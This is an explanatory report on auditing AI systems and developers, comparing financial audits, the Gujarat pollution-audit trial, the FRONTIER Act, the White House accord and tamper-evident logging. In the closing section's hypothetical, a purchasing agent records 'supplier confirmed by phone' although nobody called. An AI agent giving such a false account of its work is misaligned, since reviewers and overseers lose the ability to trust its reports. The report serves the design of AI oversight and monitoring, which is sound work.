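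The deficiency rate measures whether auditors gathered enough evidence, which affects their chance of catching a fault. Even if the rate were trustworthy, it would be weak evidence of whether auditors report the faults they catch, which is the main question and the problem that most of the Act's independence rules address.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on that question comes from pollution audits in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Highly polluting plants there must submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water.

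The system's formal rules were already strict. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, which goes further than the American rule on partners, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

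The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
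- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 per cent of the re-checks were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks, fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

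Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors under the old system reported as within the limits was 29 percentage points higher than the share found in the re-checks. Under the new system, the gap shrank to about 5 points.

Plants in the new system then polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties may explain why honest reports changed behaviour mainly at these plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants just above it.

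The random design allows the researchers to credit the package as a whole but not any one part, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and those firms reported more violations at the plants in the new system. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result, and neither can extra income alone, since a firm could have spent that income on honest work in either group.

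The evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system and stayed flat at the other plants. But the bonuses started for everyone in the new system at once, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, re-checks and random assignment are all needed together. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Randomly assigned auditors paid the old price couldn't afford to take the measurements. The argument is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

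The experiment also doesn't settle the debate about unnoticed bias. An auditor who reports a measurement without taking it knows that the number is invented. The experiment shows that better incentives can greatly reduce this deliberate false reporting, but they may do less for an accountant who has convinced herself that a client's estimate is right. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not clearly change that.

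### How far the comparison with AI audits holds

Financial auditors depend on five things that AI auditors mostly lack.

| What financial auditors have | What AI auditors have now | Could they acquire it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Early standards and individually negotiated terms | Yes, but AI systems may change faster than the standards |
| Double-entry records | Logs that often have no matching record elsewhere | Partly, where another organisation keeps its own record |
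| A notion of materiality | No common unit for different kinds of harm | Easily for payments, with difficulty for most other decisions |
| Licensing | No established equivalent for frontier AI | Yes, if a public body takes on the task |
| Legal liability | Unclear rules | Yes, through legislation or court decisions |

The most obvious gap between corporate and AI auditing is in standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that AI developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outside assessor and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An auditor who may examine only what the client agrees to show can write an accurate report that misses the main problem. Another difference is that a company's annual accounts describe a period that has ended, whereas conclusions about an AI system can, according to Brundage and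 colleagues, become misleading within days or weeks.

In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction in two accounts, so changing only one of them leaves the totals out of balance. The purchasing agent's payments can be checked in a similar way because the bank keeps its own record of each one, but there is no second record of the agent's reasons for trusting an email. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Matching records can still be false, since a fraudster can forge the documents behind both entries.

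An accounting error is *material* if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. This lets an auditor ignore a missing taxi receipt and concentrate on errors involving large sums. The idea applies to an agent that makes payments, but not to one that handles medical records, where a single leaked file may matter more than a thousand late replies. AI auditors could agree on levels of severity for each kind of harm, but they would have to compare harms that have no common unit.

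Licensing and liability depend mainly on political will. Brundage and colleagues call for both oversight of AI auditors and clearer liability rules. But liability may deter auditors less than it seems to because, as Moore and colleagues point out, lawsuits are slow and uncertain, while an unhappy client is an immediate problem.

Andersen already had all five of these things when it audited Enron. They help an auditor find faults and help others judge the work, but they don't remove the auditor's reason to keep quiet about them. AI auditing could copy all of accounting's safeguards and still have the same central weakness.

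Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, preventing developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgently exploring other ways to pay for audits. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, requiring that an outside checker be neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, even when working inside its building. The disclosure experiment and the Gujarat results suggest giving priority to who appoints and pays the auditor.

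AI developers could pay into a central pool, and an independent body could assign their auditors. This would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms did similar work and a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. Few auditors know how to examine a frontier AI developer, and any auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A second team could rerun an automated test on the same version of a model, but it couldn't so easily repeat an interview about how managers handled a warning.

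### A reviewer agent has no fee, but someone chose it

A reviewer agent has no prospect of a job with the client and no consulting work to lose. If each review starts in a fresh session, it has no earlier approvals to defend either. But the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to replace it do have interests. A purchasing manager may want suppliers paid quickly, and a software company that sells both the acting agent and the reviewer has a reason to make the pair appear to work smoothly and reliably.

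The people in charge of a reviewer can weaken its reviews without asking it to be dishonest. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year, 20 of them fraudulent, and its reviewer catches half the frauds and wrongly rejects 7 per cent of sound payments. The manager receives about 709 objections, nearly all of them mistaken, and keeps softening the reviewer's instructions until the complaints stop. The reviewer now catches 20 per cent of the frauds and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound payments. Objections fall to about 104, and frauds caught fall from 10 to 4. The reviewer's d′, which measures how well it distinguishes fraudulent payments from sound ones, is about 1.5 both before and after, so the manager has only raised the reviewer's threshold for objecting.

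A plant in Gujarat that shopped for a lenient auditor affected its reports in a similar way. The company can therefore adopt part of the solution by taking the choice of reviewer away from the purchasing department. Internal audit, which reports to the board, could select the model, control its instructions and approve any change to them. The purchasing department could still complain about false alarms, but it couldn't change the model or its instructions on its own.

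Random re-checks don't carry over as well to AI reviewers. Human auditors can become more careful when they know someone may repeat their measurements, but a fixed model won't change unless someone retrains it or rewrites its instructions. Re-checks also worked in Gujarat because violations were common, with over 40 per cent of readings above the limits, whereas fraudulent payments are rare. If the company phoned the suppliers behind a random fifth of the approved payments, it would make nearly 2,000 calls and find about two missed frauds under the original instructions, or three under the softened ones. That difference is too small to show that the reviewer had changed. If internal audit instead added 100 realistic forgeries to the payment queue, the reviewer would catch about 50 under the original instructions but only about 20 under the softened ones.

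## What external audits of AI developers cover

The purchasing agent runs on a model that another company trained, so an outside auditor could examine the developer, the model or the agent as the purchasing company uses it. An audit of the developer would check whether the developer tests for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model, protects the model from theft and acts on warnings from staff. An audit of the model would test its behaviour. Only an audit of the agent in use, including its past decisions, would reveal that nobody phoned the supplier.

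American lawmakers have concentrated on AI developers and disasters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, covers risks of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A forged email that costs 400,000 pounds falls far below these thresholds. A company could buy its agent from a developer whose audit found no problems and still know almost nothing about how the agent handles invoices.

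Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, for example if someone steals it or the developer's staff use it carelessly. They would therefore audit a developer's hardware and management as well as its software, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. The main laws and agreements are narrower and differ in what they cover.

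| Law or agreement | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audit | Whether a developer follows its own safety framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ongoing verification | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | The developer, from licensed organisations | A summary and a redacted report | Recommended repairs or, in an emergency, an order to stop using the model |
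| White House accord | Whether a developer's controls work | The developer | Left to the developer | A board committee should see that the developer fixes the problem |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | A high-risk system before it goes on sale | Often nobody, because the provider assesses itself | An entry in an EU database for most such systems | The provider can't lawfully sell the system |
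| New York City's Local Law 144 | Differences between groups in a hiring tool's results | The employer or the tool's seller | A summary of the results | Nothing automatic |

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Their audit duties depend on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

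Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework that sets out how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, then hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed the framework. If a developer fully followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report that it had complied. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the value of these audits would depend heavily on how demanding those requirements were.

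The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The Gujarat experiment removed this weakness by assigning auditors at random.

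The auditor would get access to any records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare this year's test results with last year's. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would have to justify its redactions and give the government an unredacted copy.

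Very large developers would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would have the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't press for a softer version before officials saw the original, as it might with the yearly audit, which it receives first.

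The licensing rules also give these organisations a reason to report doubtful safeguards. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. A regulator would still have to discover the failure and be willing to revoke the licence. With only a few licensed organisations, revoking a licence could leave developers without a verifier.

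After an ordinary report of problems, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. The verification organisation then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must send the government its own report within 30 days of receiving the original. The bill sets fines for failing to respond or for misrepresenting the response. Regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write would largely determine whether a developer must carry out a recommended repair.

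If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who can suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal requires a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

The weakest part of the scheme is its standard for "acceptable" safeguards, which must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, and two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions. A developer could then choose the more optimistic auditor without anyone acting improperly. The bill would require the head of GAO to report to Congress each year on how independent the auditing organisations are, which might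 reveal that developers were choosing auditors this way but wouldn't prevent it.

Congress has moved slowly. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on keeping models contained. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.

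CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits.

### State laws that the bill would replace

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

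State-required audits may never happen. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors name the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. One audit would also cost a developer less than several. But if Congress passed the bill and the Commerce Department then took years to license verification organisations, very large developers would have only the yearly compliance audit in the meantime.

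California's SB 53 relies less on auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as letting developers design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and giving government bodies a role in checking it. Disclosure lets outsiders test a developer's claims but does not replace that testing. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

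Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would be a modest remedy, but it would let a purchasing company check whether anyone had complained about the auditor whose report it was reading.

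### The White House accord

While Congress considered the bill, the White House negotiated a voluntary agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
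- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The design closely follows corporate auditing and sensibly sends the auditors' findings to directors as well as managers, but it creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

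Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor examining anything.

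The timing is also awkward, because auditors need a standard to judge against and the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors could use that month to plan or even to criticise the draft standards, but any who help to write them will later be judging their own work.

The December announcement also made the auditor's job unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Under the accord, however, the first layer monitors models, and the auditors check whether that monitoring works. If a company's internal team both runs the monitoring and assesses it, the company has one fewer layer of oversight.

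AI developers have published little about internal audit. Many have safety teams, but a safety team that reports to the managers who decide when to release a model is not an internal audit unit. The accord comes close to requiring an internal audit unit, since its internal team's reports go to the board committee. The FRONTIER Act would have outside auditors assess a developer's internal controls, but its audit provisions don't require an internal audit unit.

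According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the accord's largest gap is that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both claim to have kept the agreement, one after months of work by specialists with access to its records and the other after a short review by a firm that had helped design its controls.

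### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act mostly regulates systems and their uses. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

For most of these systems, the provider does the assessment itself by checking its own quality procedures and technical documents, then signs a declaration. An outside assessor, called a *notified body*, is required mainly for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. Providers of biometric systems can usually avoid using one by fully applying official European standards, where these exist. A provider that needs a notified body chooses and pays one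 that national authorities have approved.

A notified body can refuse or withdraw the certificate that a provider needs to sell the system. It can also demand training data and, if other evidence is insufficient, access to the model. The public doesn't normally see its full report. Since lawmakers have postponed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027, there is little evidence yet about how well this works for AI.

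The purchasing agent would probably not need a conformity assessment, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The developer of the model it runs on might have separate duties, because the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases.

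### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of compulsory audits of AI decisions. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

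The audit centres on a simple calculation. The auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women:

impact ratio for women = (36/150) / (60/200) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate who sues.

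The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses good employees. A program that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 and do very well in the audit. A purchasing agent could likewise treat small and large suppliers equally and still pay every fraudulent invoice it received.

Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Under 5 per cent of the employers had therefore posted audits, but the true rate of compliance is unknown because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. An employer has nothing to publish if it doesn't use such a tool, or if it has decided, perhaps out of self-interest, that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough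 for the law to apply. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from an employer that is ignoring the law.

The city did little to tell them apart. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

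Of the four factors in the chain, the law failed mostly at reach. The results covered only employers that had admitted to using a tool and then commissioned an audit, however well auditors calculated the ratios. Penalties are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though they can accumulate daily. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer with a poor ratio that publishing it was riskier than withholding it.

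This evidence about compulsory audits is discouraging, but it only partly applies to AI developers. A city can't easily tell which of its thousands of employers use a hiring tool. The few companies that spend billions of dollars on frontier models are well known, so an Illinois official won't need complaints from the public to notice that one of them has filed no audit. Employers also decided for themselves what the law covered, and a similar problem could arise if developers have wide freedom to define the scope of their audits.

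### Audits of governments' own AI

A public auditor can examine an AI system that a government agency uses to decide who gets a benefit or an inspection, without being hired by the agency. GAO, which works for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework* in 2021 to guide audits of federal agencies' systems. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

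In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems against a common set of requirements, and only three met them all. Problems in the others included weak control over who could use the system and failure to check for bias. Nine systems are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but the audit made public findings that the agencies probably would not have publicized themselves.

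This arrangement solves the problem of who appoints the auditor better than anything proposed for private developers, because the agency neither selects the auditor nor pays a fee it could withdraw. It depends on public auditors who understand AI. The FRONTIER Act would not extend the arrangement, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

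Two developers have voluntarily brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
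|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each of the four organisations works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement is deeper and OpenAI's is broader. A METR employee who can freely read internal discussions might find a problem that nobody had thought to include in a contract, while an assessor with an agreed scope is more likely to find expected problems. OpenAI's four organisations have different specialities, and if their scopes overlap, the other three might notice a fault that one misses. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

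OpenAI's right to request delays in publication could matter more than its right to redact. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before a release, a month's delay means customers learn of it after they have started using the model. But a short delay can be justified, for instance to fix a security hole before criminals read about it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but METR has less power. A bank examiner represents an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and if it finds something alarming, its main recourse is to publish what it found.

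### Four levels of assurance

A company buying from an AI developer can't tell from the words "independently audited" whether the auditor spent a week with the model or a year with the developer's internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to make this difference clear. The levels rank how much an audit can establish, not how safe the developer is, so a careless developer could receive a damning report at a high level.

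At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Current assessments reach about this level at best. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at risks across the organisation. At AAL-3, they assume even less. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company.

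Suppose a developer says that it tests every model to see whether it follows hidden instructions in emails. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat the test on the version the developer supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read internal records and interview staff, and might learn that the developer skipped the test for a version it released in a hurry. Neither auditor could rule out a second, hidden set of records.

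Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They say nobody can yet perform audits at the two highest levels. Compulsory audits in the next few years will therefore depend on a fair amount of honesty from developers, backed by penalties for lying. Financial audits also depend on honesty, but financial auditors can at least confirm a cash balance with the bank.

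Because audit results go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They also propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, reviews of major releases and incidents as they happen, and continuous monitoring of fast-changing software. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea by giving a verification organisation seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

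### Whether to make audits compulsory

The best argument for making audits mandatory is that outsiders can't check a developer's safety claims from public information. Some of the relevant details, such as how a company stops its model from helping to make weapons, should stay secret. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor could solve this problem by seeing those details and publishing only the conclusions. If audits were voluntary, the developer would decide when to start, how much to show and whether to stop, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

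Critics reply that the methods aren't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle, but says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and can't easily predict how people will use a system.

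Immature methods are a serious problem for auditors who have to decide whether a model is safe enough. They matter much less for auditors checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled a warning, because documents and interviews can answer those questions. This is a reason to begin with compliance, as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit does, and to be cautious about that audit's broader judgement of adequacy.

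There may also be too few auditors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and under the accord all six companies are to hire auditors by the end of December. Larger accounting firms could supply staff, but few of them understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract specialised work. The FRONTIER Act also allows subcontracting, and very large developers would have at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verification organisation with room for a client. These measures allow more time but don't create expertise. If a few specialists end up checking every developer, a method that misses a fault at one company will probably miss it at the others. Reviewer agents with shared training are subject to the same common-cause failure.

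A weak audit could be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a dangerous system. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a general endorsement. The usual remedy is to make auditors state what they left out, and the FRONTIER Act would require its verification organisations to do so. But most customers will read the summary, which the developer publishes under the bill. Having the auditor write the summary as well would be a simple improvement.

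Developers also worry about giving outsiders their most valuable secrets. Companies in other industries accept this risk when they show their accounts to financial auditors or hire security testers to break into their computers, usually under strict contracts. A stolen model could do more damage than leaked accounts, so reading rooms and background checks seem reasonable. Redaction is more open to abuse, because the developer decides what to remove. For reports by verification organisations, the FRONTIER Act would let federal and state officials challenge a redaction, and the Commerce Department would have to review it within 30 days. That is a better safeguard than a developer's promise to redact narrowly.

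Audits cost more as the level of assurance rises. The cost is minor for a developer that spends $1 billion on AI but would matter for a ten-person company, which is why the FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its spending thresholds from audits.

Many of the people making the case for audits would benefit from them. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, as *Fortune* discloses above her article. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, which Schellman already has. She also praises a new product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal. OpenAI has since given access to four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

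People who have tried to audit AI developers know more than most about what goes wrong, and having an interest doesn't make them mistaken. But it does affect which remedies they are likely to favour. Assurance firms have more reason to call for more audits and higher standards of entry than for a system in which a public body assigns them to clients at a fixed fee. Brundage and colleagues do urge exploring other ways to pay auditors. Desai recommends disclosing commercial relationships and managing conflicts of interest, but leaves the developer to choose its assessor.

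## The records a reviewer relies on, and how the weakest condition limits a check

A reviewer with good judgement and no ties to the people it checks can still approve a fraud if its records are false or incomplete. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "supplier confirmed by phone" beside the fraudster's account number, although nobody called. A reviewer agent that reads only the supplier's file sees what it would see after an honest change, and so does an auditor who reads the same file in the spring. Either would have to look outside the file to tell the difference. In the chain from reach to effect, this is a failure to catch the fault, but a more capable reviewer with the same records wouldn't fix it.

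### Bank balances that didn't exist

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY had approved its accounts. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Kahn (2020), *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, EY checked the money between 2016 and 2018 by relying on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee. These appeared to show funds at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements that the banks there later called spurious.

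EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and said even very robust audits might not uncover one like it. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) still concluded that the auditors had breached their professional duties in all three years. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The regulator can't legally name the firm, but The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) identifies it as EY.

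The Italian dairy company Parmalat had done something similar with €3.95 billion that it claimed to hold at Bank of America. The SEC (2003) alleged that a subsidiary's auditors approved its accounts on the basis of a forged confirmation from the bank. According to Kahn, Parmalat had told the auditors, from Grant Thornton, to send their confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its lawyers. In December 2003, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank for an official confirmation. The bank exposed the fraud in a three-line fax (Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*).

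The auditors in both cases bore some blame. Parmalat managers testified that two senior figures at Grant Thornton's Italian affiliate had helped to set up the scheme. But the cases still show how much an auditor can miss by not asking the bank directly.

### Evidence straight from the source

American auditing rules rank evidence by its origin and by how it reaches the auditor. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original is more reliable than a copy. A client's screenshot of its bank balance is therefore weak evidence, even if it shows an account at a real bank. More screenshots would hardly help, because more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

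The route matters because the standard doesn't expect auditors to be experts at authenticating documents. For cash, PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to confirm the balance with the bank or look directly at the bank's information. The auditor must send the request and receive the answer without going through the client. If the reply comes from an unexpected address, someone may have intercepted it. This version of the standard took effect in 2025, so it didn't govern the Wirecard audits, but the principle is old. Kahn quotes a senior auditor at a rival firm who compared confirming bank balances to "day-one training at audit school".

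Auditors still use many documents that arrive through the client. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, they must find out how the company obtained and handled electronic documents from outside sources, and test either the documents or the company's controls over them. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets an auditor skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone altered the document enough to make it unreliable. This saves work on routine documents, but a forger will try to make a document appear to qualify for the exception.

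The purchasing company can apply the same rules to its phone call. If the agent can edit a supplier's phone number as well as its bank details, the number on file may lead to the fraudster, just as Parmalat's address led to its lawyer. The reviewer should take the number from a record that the agent can't change. The caller should ask the supplier to state its account number, rather than read out the new one and ask whether it is right. Similarly, the PCAOB says that a written request that leaves the balance blank may produce more reliable evidence than one with the balance filled in, though fewer people will return it.

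### Who could falsify the record of an AI decision

The bank has no record of why the agent trusted the email, so a reviewer who wants to know why depends on records from the system it is checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank these records by who could still falsify them without anyone noticing. In the table, the operator is the company running the agent, and the provider is the company supplying it.

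| Grade | Record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, the operator, the provider or whoever hosts the system |
| 1 | Ordinary logs kept by the operator or provider | The operator, the provider or the host, but not the agent |
| 2 | Signed logs that reveal later tampering | The provider, by inventing a record before it enters the log |
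| 3 | Records made in verified hardware | Someone who defeats the hardware's protection, possibly its manufacturer |

The grade 2 logs use *hashing*, a calculation that turns any record into a short code. Changing one character of the record produces a different code. The logging software hashes every record, combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this pairing and hashing until a single code, the *root*, represents the whole log. An outside organisation keeps a dated copy of the root.

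Suppose the reviewer objects to a payment in March and a manager deletes the objection in May. The altered log no longer produces the root that the outsider has held since March, so the auditor knows that someone changed it. The auditor can check one record in a log of 10,000 payments by recalculating the root from that record and at most 14 other codes. The method reveals the change but doesn't restore the objection, so the company still needs a backup.

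Hashing can't reveal that a record was already false when it entered the log. Grade 3 addresses this by running the agent in a protected part of a processor, which the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software that ran, and the auditor compares that software with the published version. The records carry a signature that only this software could have produced.

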